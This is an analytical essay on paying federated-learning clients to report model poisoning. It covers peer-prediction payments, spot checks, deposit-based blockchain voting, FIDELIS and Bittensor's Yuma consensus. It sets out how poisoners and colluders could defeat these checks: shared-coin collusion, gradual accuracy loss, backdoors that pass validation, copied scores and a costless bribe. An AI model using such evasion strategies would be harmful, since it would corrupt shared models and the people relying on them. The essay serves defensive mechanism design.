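But the main analysis assumes that getting the information takes no effort, and the reward may be too small for a client that has to run a test. The expected payment, once adjusted for the number of rounds, is the square of the covariance between the two clients' reports, so a small covariance gives a much smaller payment. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that the determinant may not be the best choice for encouraging effort, and that Kong designed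 a later mechanism partly to improve on this.

### A shared coin pays better than the truth

Suppose some clients agree to ignore the model and raise an alarm whenever a shared coin lands heads. Any two of these clients' reports always match on the same round and match half the time on different rounds, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each on average. A colluder paired with an honest client earns 0 on average, because the coin is unrelated to the poisoning.

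If a share s of clients collude and the server forms pairs at random, a colluder earns 0.5s on average and an honest client earns 0.157(1 − s). The two are equal when s = 0.157/0.657, or about 24%. Above that, no colluder can gain by becoming honest on its own. Colluders earn more than they would if everybody were honest when they make up more than about 31% of clients. If testing costs 0.05 on this scale, the two thresholds fall to 16% and 21%.

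Better tests wouldn't help the honest clients much. Even perfect reporters would earn only 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, because their reports would vary only as much as the poisoning does, which is less than the maximum variation of a fair coin.

This is consistent with the proofs, which assume that clients' reports have nothing in common except what the test reveals. Gao and colleagues argue that this assumption is often false. For example, students grading essays can all see an essay's length and agree on a grade based on that, without reading the essay. They prove that once participants share a second signal like this, no method can guarantee that honesty earns the most if it relies only on their reports and has no advance knowledge of how they are correlated.

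Federated clients have many such signals. They all receive the same global model, so they could raise an alarm whenever its first parameter ends in an even digit. They could also raise alarms in odd-numbered rounds. Shnayder and colleagues prevent this by giving each person the tasks in a different random order, but clients can't test a model before the round that produces it.

Secret pairing gives some protection against collusion. If two colluders knew when the server would compare them with each other, they could use the coin only in those rounds and report honestly otherwise, and even a group of two would profit. When pairs are secret, colluders have to use the coin in every round and earn nothing when paired with an honest peer. Secrecy therefore creates the 24% threshold, but it doesn't stop larger groups, and a single attacker can form one with fake clients.

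### Spot checks may work better alone

A server that can check some reports against the truth could use peer prediction for the rest. Gao and colleagues compared this combination with a simpler scheme, in which the server pays a fixed amount for every unchecked report. They proved that the combination needs at least as many checks as the simpler scheme, for every peer-prediction method they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the correlations.

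To see why, suppose that in the coin example testing a model costs 0.02 and the server scores a checked report with Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, using the truth in place of a peer's report. An honest client then earns 2 × 0.16 × 0.7 = 0.224 per checked report, and one that follows the coin earns 0. With spot checks alone, testing is worthwhile if the server checks at least about 9% of reports, the share k at which 0.224k = 0.02.

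With peer prediction for the unchecked reports, the clients can earn 0.5 on each of those by following the coin together. For honesty to pay everyone at least as much, the server needs

0.224k + 0.157(1 − k) − 0.02 ≥ 0.5(1 − k)

which requires it to check 64% of reports. The checks now have to outweigh the profits from collusion as well as the cost of testing. Under the simpler scheme, by contrast, what the other clients do doesn't affect anyone's pay, so there is nothing to collude about.

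Dasgupta and Ghosh seem to reach the opposite conclusion, calling random checks very wasteful and proving that even a tiny share of trusted reporters, mixed in among the peers, rules out the equilibria in which nobody makes an effort. But they consider clients that guess independently and earn 0, so a small chance of meeting an honest peer is enough to make effort earn more than guessing. It isn't enough when clients can instead use a coin that pays 0.5. Even without a coin, the payments would have to be large. If 1% of peers are trusted and everyone else guesses, a client that tests earns 0.00157 per round, so the server would have to multiply the payments by about 640 to cover a testing cost of 1.

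A possible compromise is the hierarchy that de Alfaro and colleagues proposed for peer grading in 2015. The instructor checks the students at the top, and students in each lower layer earn their reward by agreeing with someone in the layer above. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does the next, and so on down. A federated server could do the same with its clients, although colluding clients in the upper layers would mislead everyone below them.

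Gao and colleagues also report that a grading system based on spot checks worked well over three years in a large class. But grades cost the instructor nothing, and the comparison of the two approaches is based only on the number of checks. A federated server that pays in money also has to consider the size of the payments.

### The minimum bonus for a checked report

Let c be the cost of testing a model, k the share of a client's reports that the server checks, and b the bonus for a report that is checked and found correct. If testing always gave the right answer and not testing always gave the wrong one, testing would raise the client's expected bonus by kb, so b would have to be at least c/k to cover the cost. With a cost of 1 and 5% of reports checked, the bonus would have to be at least 20.

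In reality, a client sometimes guesses right without testing and sometimes gets it wrong after a test. If g is how much a test raises the probability of a correct report, the requirement becomes

b ≥ c / (k · g)

Whether g is positive depends on which models the server checks. If it checks rounds at random and attackers poison 5% of them, a client that always stays silent is right more often than a careful one, so g is negative and no bonus is large enough. If the server instead ensures that half of the checked models are poisoned, a careful client is right 85% of the time and a client that doesn't test is right only 50% of the time, so g = 0.35. The bonus must then be at least 57 if the server checks 5% of reports, and 286 if it checks 1%.

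At the minimum bonus of 57, the careful client earns about 2.4 per round on average, well above its cost of 1, because the server also pays for lucky guesses. A client that guesses earns 1.4. If the server instead paid 28.6 for a correct checked report and charged 28.6 for a wrong one, the guesser would earn nothing on average and the careful client exactly 1. But the server can only charge a client that has already put up money, such as a deposit.

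Another advantage of staged attacks over paying for real alarms is that an attacker's accomplice can't detect them from inside knowledge. The accomplice knows which rounds the attacker will poison, but not which models the server has poisoned as a test, so it misses every staged attack unless it checks the models. The drawback is that the server pays clients to notice only the attacks it can stage.

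### What federated learning has used these payments for

The closest application is *Incentives for Federated Learning* (Liu and Wei, 2020), which pays clients for submitting the models they really trained. The server runs a client's model on a set of images and compares its answers with the correct labels or, if there are none, with another client's answers. The payment rule is correlated agreement, applied across images instead of rounds, so clients report what an image shows rather than whether a model is poisoned.

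In the experiments, two networks classified images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the researchers replaced up to half of their answers with wrong ones. In most settings, the payment fell as more answers were changed, with or without correct labels. The results were more erratic on CIFAR-10 when an attacker influenced 30% of the comparison answers. The experiments confirm that the formula penalises bad answers, but they don't test whether it deters lying, because the researchers changed the answers themselves.

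Liu and Wei also prove that, for yes-or-no answers, honesty still pays best when a share γ of clients is malicious, as long as

(1 − γ)/γ > (best possible h − f) / (honest clients' h − f)

If honest clients do as well as possible, this allows up to half of all clients to be malicious. If their h − f is 0.7 and the best possible is 0.9, the limit is about 44%. Below these limits, the remaining clients should stay honest even if the malicious ones invert the best possible answers. The 24% threshold in the coin example is much lower because it marks the point where colluding becomes more profitable than honesty. A scheme can therefore give the remaining clients reason to stay honest and still pay colluders more than anyone else.

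*Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) rewards each contribution of training data according to its influence, meaning how much it improves the model's predictions. The paper shows that, for regression models, providing accurate data is an equilibrium. The same authors' later work on budget-bounded payments uses influence to keep the total reward in proportion to the value of the model. That would be useful for alarms too, since several of the payments above have to grow very large when poisoning is rare. But in both cases the clients supply data and don't report on poisoning.

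*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) uses payments to discourage clients from manipulating their updates. When clients' data differ, a client that means no harm may still exaggerate its update to get a model that suits its own data better. In one of the paper's examples, four clients would settle on a parameter of 1.25. The first client, which would prefer 0, triples its update and moves the parameter to about 0.94. This cuts its own loss from 1.56 to 0.88 but raises the third client's from 3.69 to 5.39.

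Chakarov and colleagues designed payments that balance out across clients, so the server needs no budget, and proved that a client then gains very little by exaggerating if the others are honest. In tests on handwritten characters, tweets and Shakespeare's text, the payments removed the incentive to manipulate. The clients in this work send updates, not reports of poisoning, but the same motive could lead clients to report poisoning falsely. A hospital that finds the new global model worse for its own patients might call it poisoned to get the old one back.

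As of late 2026, no published system appears to use peer prediction to pay for poisoning alarms. Recent incentive schemes, including one by Commey and colleagues, mostly pay for contributions to training. So there are no experiments on how clients would respond to payments for alarms, and the case for such payments rests on theory developed for restaurant reviews, image labels and student essays.

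### Rare poisoning and clients that disagree

Unlike those examples, poisoning is rare, at least in a system that works. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that their payment shrinks to zero as one answer becomes nearly certain. The table shows this effect for clients with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1. The third column is the factor by which the server must multiply payments to cover a testing cost of 1. The last column is roughly how many rounds it takes, with one comparison per round, before an honest client's average pay is two standard errors above zero.

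| Rounds poisoned | Honest client's average pay | Factor needed | Share of colluders at which the coin pays better | Rounds to see the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.157 | 6.4 | 24% | 65 |
| 5% | 0.047 | 21.5 | 8.5% | 610 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 103 | 1.9% | 13,000 |

When attackers poison 1% of rounds, three colluders among 100 clients are enough to make following the coin more profitable than honesty. The payments are also mostly noise, and a client that runs 50 rounds may well lose money by being honest. Comparing each report with those of several peers would reduce the noise. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* aims for a stronger guarantee, that honesty raises a client's chance of reaching any given score and not just its average score. When the share of poisoned rounds drops from 20% to 5%, Kong's payments shrink by a factor of 11, compared with 3.4 for Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

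Spot checks with staged attacks avoid this problem, because the server decides how many of the checked models are poisoned.

Non-IID data cause a different problem by reducing payments to the clients that can detect an attack. Suppose every attack affects only cars, and four of ten clients have pictures of cars. If one of those four is paired at random, the chance that its peer also has pictures of cars is only three in nine. Otherwise, the peer has h = f and the average payment is 0. With 20% of rounds poisoned, the clients that can detect the attack therefore earn 0.052 on average instead of 0.157. If only one client has pictures of cars, it earns nothing on average, although its alarms are the most valuable.

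Conversely, clients can earn a lot by making the same mistakes. Two hospitals with similar, unusual patients might use tests that can't detect poisoning but flag the same 30% of models. If the server compares their reports with each other, each hospital earns 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, nearly three times what careful clients earn, though neither has lied. Peer prediction rewards whatever two reports have in common, and the server can't tell from the reports alone whether that is poisoning or a shared quirk in the data.

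Shnayder and colleagues' method allows clients to differ in skill, but only if every pair's reports are correlated in the same direction. Two clients with opposite needs may break this rule, because a model that suits one looks wrong to the other. Kong's method tolerates such a pair. Both methods assume that rounds are alike, but federated training changes over time. If immature models give all clients more false alarms in early rounds, their reports match more often within a round than across rounds, and the server also pays them for this extra agreement. Comparing reports only from nearby rounds would reduce the effect.

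### Attackers who want something other than money

All of these methods assume that clients care about reports only because of the payments. Shnayder and colleagues state this assumption and give an example that breaks it, in which someone misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. An attacker's accomplice also has a motive other than payment.

Suppose a backdoor is worth 1,000 to the attacker, and the server decides by a vote like BaFFLe's, with ten validators and a quorum of five. Two validators already lie. If a third stays silent, the chance that the server rejects the poisoned model falls from about 94% to 85%, so its silence is worth about 90 to the attacker.

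The accomplice knows the model is poisoned, so it expects 80% of its honest peers to raise an alarm. An alarm would earn it 0.80 for agreement minus 0.24 for chance agreement, or 0.56. Silence would earn it 0.20 − 0.76 = −0.56. Lying by staying silent therefore costs it 1.12 times the factor by which the server multiplies payments. A factor of 6.4 is just enough to cover honest clients' testing costs, and at that factor the accomplice loses about 7 by lying. To make the lie unprofitable, the server would have to raise the factor to about 80 and pay every honest client more than twelve times what testing costs it.

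To outbid an attacker, the server would need to know roughly what a successful attack was worth, and the attacker can respond by choosing a more valuable target. Peer-prediction payments can persuade a lazy client to run the poisoning test, but if a client wants the attack to succeed, the server still needs a quorum, a filter or some other limit on the damage a false report can do.

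## Votes backed by deposits: blockchain federated learning

A system can't collect a fine from a client that has put up no money, so some systems require a deposit, or stake, before a client may submit an update or vote on one. The client loses the deposit if it misbehaves. Most of these systems also replace the central server with a blockchain so that no single party controls the global model. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no participant can alter it alone. Programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, hold the deposits, count the votes and pay the winners automatically.

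Deposits also make fake identities less useful. If every account has one free vote, an attacker can open a hundred accounts and cast a hundred votes. The usual remedy, described in *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025), is to weight each vote by the money the account has staked, so that an attacker gains nothing by splitting one stake among many accounts. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, add that stakes make attacks more expensive and spread the risk of running the system among its participants.

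### How deposits and votes work together

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, combined deposits with a majority vote. A round runs as follows:

1. The system picks some clients at random as proposers, which train the model, and others as validators. Each puts down a fixed deposit.
2. The proposers upload their models, and the blockchain averages them.
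3. Each validator tests the average on its own data. It votes to reject if its score is more than 5% below the previous round's.
4. If more than half of the validators vote to accept, the average becomes the new global model. Otherwise the system discards it.

Validators that voted with the majority get their deposits back and share the deposits of the minority. If the validators reject the model, every proposer's deposit goes into a pool, which the proposers of the next accepted model divide. The system permanently removes any client that can no longer afford a deposit.

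Suppose 45 validators each deposit 8 tokens, and 40 vote to accept. The other five lose their deposits, a total of 40 tokens, so each member of the majority gains 1. If all 45 agree, nobody gains anything. The tokens only move between validators, so as a group they earn nothing to cover the cost of testing.

An attacker can pass the test by lowering accuracy gradually. A 4% loss per round never exceeds the tolerance, but ten such rounds reduce a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%. Most backdoors would also pass, since they hardly affect a model's overall score. Dong and colleagues leave backdoors out of scope by assuming that attackers want to reduce the model's general performance.

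### Paid for matching, not for being right

Suppose a validator gains r if its vote matches the majority and loses d if it doesn't, and it expects to match with probability p. Voting with the expected majority is then profitable on average if

p · r > (1 − p) · d

With r = 2 and d = 8, p has to be above 80%. The condition doesn't include whether the model is really poisoned.

Suppose a clinic has rare images that reveal a backdoor and is 95% sure the model is poisoned. The other validators have no such images, so the clinic thinks there is only a 10% chance that the majority will vote to reject it.

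| Clinic's vote | Chance of matching | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reject (its honest opinion) | 10% | 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 8 = −7 |
| Accept | 90% | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = +1 |

The clinic ends up with 8 fewer tokens if it votes honestly than if it votes falsely, and the difference would be the same if the clinic were 100% sure. It can't abstain, because Dong and colleagues' system removes clients that don't put down the deposit.

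Dong and colleagues present a proof that malicious clients have no reason to vote dishonestly. If a share s of the validators is malicious, each malicious validator loses d when s is below one half and gains d(1 − s)/s when it is above. Treating every value of s from 0 to 1 as equally likely, they calculate an average loss of 0.31d per vote.

The proof oddly treats a panel that is 90% malicious as no less likely than one that is 10% malicious, even though the paper assumes that most clients are honest. Correcting this would only increase the liars' losses. The more serious problem is that the proof counts only tokens and ignores what a successful attack is worth. It also assumes that honest validators all vote the same way. The proof therefore shows only that a group that expects to be outvoted loses money, which applies to the clinic as much as to a liar.

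### What the experiments tested

Dong and colleagues simulated 50 clients with 64 tokens each. In every round, five proposers trained and the other 45 clients voted. The tasks were predicting loan defaults from IID data and recognising ten diseases in chest X-rays from non-IID data. Malicious proposers trained on wrong labels but kept their models close to the previous global model. The table gives accuracy for the loans and, for the X-rays, the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

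| Malicious clients | Loans, no defence | Loans, deposits and votes | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, deposits and votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Plain averaging reached 0.975 and 0.695 without attackers, so the defence came close to undoing the damage. But the malicious clients voted honestly in these runs, because Dong and colleagues took their proof to rule out dishonest votes. They also don't compare the system with a version that has the same vote but no deposits, so it is unclear how much the deposits contributed.

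The researchers tested lying validators separately, with only honest proposers. The liars ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds, which follows almost directly from the set-up. Even with 40% malicious clients, at most 20 of the 45 validators were liars, so they lost every vote on which the honest validators agreed. At the smallest deposit of 2 tokens, a liar runs out after losing 32 votes, which takes about 36 rounds because each client votes in nine rounds out of ten. Honest mistakes could change this, because 20 liars voting to reject a clean model need only three mistaken honest validators to win.

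Honest proposers lost money too, because one bad model can cost all five proposers their deposits. With 40% malicious clients, an honest proposer has an 89% chance of sharing a round with at least one attacker. Validators still accepted the model in most rounds, but Dong and colleagues found that large deposits drove out honest clients sooner when many clients were malicious. Small deposits slowed training because attackers stayed longer.

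### FIDELIS: voting on the detector

*FIDELIS* uses a blockchain and votes but has no deposits or rewards. Each client builds a candidate poisoning detector, called a judge model, and the clients vote to choose one, so that they don't have to rely on a single party to supply it.

To build a judge, a client trains the initial model on a public dataset and records nine statistics, such as mean, range and skew, about each batch's gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the parameters). It summarises each statistic over all batches with five numbers, giving 45 per training run. After many simulated runs, the client fits an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points as suspicious if they are quickly separated from the rest.

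Every client then tests every judge on clean public data and votes for those that raise no alarm. The clients encrypt these votes, add them up in encrypted form, and decrypt only the totals. The judge with the most votes wins. In the training rounds, each client runs all the updates through the winning judge and publishes its signed votes, and the majority decides.

Testing judges only on clean data measures their false-alarm rate but not their hit rate. A malicious client could get a perfect score by submitting a judge that never raises an alarm. The winning judge also stays the same throughout training and every client has a copy, so an attacker can check its update against the judge before submitting it. Honest clients all run the same judge on the same public data, so they should get the same answer. Their votes confirm that the calculation is correct but add none of the private knowledge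 that makes client reports valuable.

The experiments used 4,800 pet photographs as public data. Each client had 800 pictures from a separate set of 25,000 cat and dog pictures. Attackers mislabelled dogs as cats, poisoning 35% of their data. With 50, 100 or 150 clients, a quarter of them malicious, the judge detected about 95–100% of poisoned updates from the sixth epoch onwards, after a dip in the fifth.

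The judge's false alarms were a bigger problem. The F1 score, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of flagged updates that are poisoned, was mostly 70–75%. If the judge caught 97% of attackers and had an F1 score of 72.5%, only 58% of the updates it flagged were poisoned. Among 100 clients, it would flag 24 of the 25 attackers and about 18 of the 75 honest clients.

The global model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% of clients malicious. But even at 35%, only about 12% of all training images had wrong labels, and the network was pretrained on other images. It might have done nearly as well without the defense, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy in that case.

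The time needed to create the judge grew in proportion to the number of clients as that number rose from 25 to 200. This doesn't include using the judge, which takes 22,500 checks per round if each of 150 clients checks all 150 updates. The paper suggests letting smaller groups of clients do the checking in future.

### Yuma consensus: scores weighted by stake

Bittensor is a working network in which people earn a cryptocurrency, TAO, for providing AI services. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), it had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting protein structures. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. A subnet's miners together receive 41% of its new coins, its validators another 41%, and its owner 18%.

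The validators score quality and don't report poisoning, but they raise the same problem of how to pay for judgements that nobody can check. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains how the network combines their scores. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. The example has three validators:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for the miner | Score after clipping |
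|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 35% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 25% | 0.90 | 0.25 |

B and C, who hold 60% of the stake, both support a score of at least 0.25, so the limit is 0.25. Clipping higher scores to this limit reduces the miner's stake-weighted score from 0.39 to 0.23, so C can't enrich a friend by overrating them.

A validator's pay depends on its "bonds" with miners. Its bond with a miner is its share of the miner's stake-weighted score, averaged over time. The validator earns that share of a pot that grows with the miner's income. The full penalty for overrating cuts C's new bond from 57% to 27%, which reduces C's income but leaves its stake intact. *PolyLink* (2025), a platform for running language models, takes part of a validator's stake if its score is too far from the median.

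Suppose A finds a serious fault in the miner and scores it zero. B and C still have 60% of the stake, so the limit stays at 0.25 and the miner keeps most of its score. A's bond with the miner shrinks towards zero, and so does A's income from it. Because a validator's scores must add up to 1, A has to give the 0.20 it used to give this miner to others, where the network may clip it. Like the clinic, A loses money when it is the only one to notice a problem.

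The method also requires honest participants to hold most of the stake, and even that may not be enough. Bittensor's longer technical account, also called *Yuma Consensus*, describes simulations in which honest participants held 60% of the stake and the other participants colluded. To keep their share, the honest participants had to provide 60% of the network's useful work if validators' scores didn't vary, but 73% if the scores had a standard deviation of 40% of their mean.

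The network has also trained models from participants' updates, which is closer to federated learning. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, in which validators measure how much each update reduces the model's loss on random text. The system trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, averaging the updates of the 15 best-rated contributors in each round. *Covenant-72B* (2026) used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Poor updates score badly, but an update could score well despite adding a backdoor that leaves ordinary text unaffected. In the smaller run, the list of 15 contributors came only from the validator with the largest stake, so the other validators' scores affected contributors' pay but not the model.

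### Copied scores and hidden votes

Bittensor validators can copy each other's scores instead of doing the work themselves. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that many large validators used to wait for the others' scores to become public and then submit the stake-weighted median. Since the network rewards agreement, copiers earned more per unit of stake than any single honest validator.

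To counter copying, the network has validators submit their scores in encrypted form and reveals them later, so a copier has only old scores to work from. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by the network's developer Opentensor, simulated a copier with 5% of the stake on 30 subnets, using real scores. Hiding the scores for between 1.2 and 22.8 hours reduced the copier's return to below that of the median validator on 20 subnets, but not on the other ten. The return never fell below 82% of the median on any subnet. Below that level, the copier would do better to entrust its stake to another validator for an 18% fee.

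Hiding votes works only if old scores go out of date, as Bittensor acknowledges. It is a poor fit for poisoning alarms because poisoning is rare, so a lazy client can vote "clean" every time without seeing anyone else's vote. Hiding votes also doesn't stop colluders, who can agree on their answers privately.

### Random committees and appeals

Choosing validators at random makes it harder for colluders to fill a committee. The table shows the risk for a committee of ten drawn from a large pool of clients.

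| Dishonest clients | Dishonest majority (six or more) | Five or more dishonest members |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 17% | 37% |

The last column matters under Dong and colleagues' rule because a tie counts as a rejection, so five liars can block any clean model. Even the 0.6% risk adds up to a 47% chance of at least one dishonest majority over 100 rounds, and an attacker may need only one to plant a backdoor. With 40% dishonest clients, larger committees reduce the risk of a dishonest majority to about 6% for 50 members and 2% for 100, but more clients then have to do the testing. Honest mistakes make all these figures worse, as they did for BaFFLe's quorum.

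Wang and Zhao rank clients by reputation, divide the ranking into layers and draw members from each layer, favouring clients with better reputations. Members sit out for a while after serving, so the same few can't judge every round.

An appeal could correct an unlucky draw. Neither Dong and colleagues' system nor *FIDELIS* allows appeals, but a system that did could let a client that lost a vote put down another deposit to have a larger committee test the model again. If the larger committee also lacked the rare images, the clinic would lose a second deposit. It would need validators with similar data, or a way to submit its images as evidence, as clients do in DTrust, although this reduces their privacy somewhat.

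### A bribe that costs nothing

Paying validators for agreement makes them vulnerable to what blockchain designers call the "P + epsilon attack". Suppose a validator earns 1 if its vote matches the majority and loses its deposit of 8 if it doesn't. An attacker who has poisoned a model publicly promises 10 to every validator that votes to accept it and ends up in the minority.

| Validator's vote | If the majority rejects | If the majority accepts |
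|---|---|---|
| Reject | +1 | −8 |
| Accept, without the promise | −8 | +1 |
| Accept, with the promise | +2 | +1 |

With the promise, a validator earns more by accepting, whatever the others do. If all the validators see this and care only about money, they all vote to accept, so nobody is in the minority and the attacker pays nothing. The attacker only has to convince them that it could pay, for instance by locking the money in a smart contract. Larger deposits force it to show that it could pay more, but they don't prevent the attack, because the majority never loses its deposits.

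Hiding the votes gives little protection, because the attacker can wait until they become public before paying. Choosing the committee at the last moment leaves the attacker less time to contact its members, but the attacker can make the same offer to every client in advance.

The trick fails if payments depend on the truth. A validator that accepted a model known to be poisoned would lose its deposit however the others voted, so the attacker would have to actually pay the bribes. Opentensor's working paper suggests occasional tests with known answers for this reason. If the network tests 5% of reports and a false report is worth 10 to a client, the fine has to exceed 200, and a deposit of that size ensures that the client can pay it. But somebody has to prepare the tests and keep them secret, and it isn't clear who would do this in a system without a trusted server.

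### Who can afford a vote

Voting with deposits assumes that honest clients put down most of the money, rather than that most clients are honest. If 100 honest clients have each deposited 64 tokens, an attacker needs 101 accounts and 6,464 tokens to outnumber them. The attacker may get all of those tokens back, since winning voters keep their deposits.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed nearly two years of records from 64 Bittensor subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake, and in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts could form a majority. Validators' rewards correlated much more strongly with their stake (0.80–0.95) than with how closely their scores matched the consensus (about 0.5). The data end in February 2025, just before a major change to the network's rules, so these findings may no longer hold. Lui and Sun work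 for FLock.io, a company in the same field that helped fund Dong and colleagues' research.

They propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, which would increase the number of accounts needed for a majority. But a rich participant could get around this by splitting its stake among several accounts, which weighting votes by stake is meant to make pointless.

Poor participants, by contrast, can quickly run out of tokens. Suppose the clinic starts with 64 tokens and, because its patients are unusual, disagrees with the majority in 30% of votes. If we ignore its small winnings, it runs out after about seven votes with a deposit of 32, or about 107 with a deposit of 2. A bank with 6,400 tokens could disagree just as often and last a hundred times as long. Dong and colleagues gave every client the same number of tokens, so their experiments don't show what happens when some are much richer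 than others.

Smaller penalties for smaller offences would help. Wang and Zhao give each client a compliance score between 0 and 1, and reduce its reward and deposit in proportion. If a client has deposited 50 and could earn 10, a score of 0.9 means it receives 9 and loses 5, while a score of 0 means it receives nothing and loses all 50. But the forfeited money goes to the organisation that commissioned the model, which gives that organisation a financial reason to find violations.
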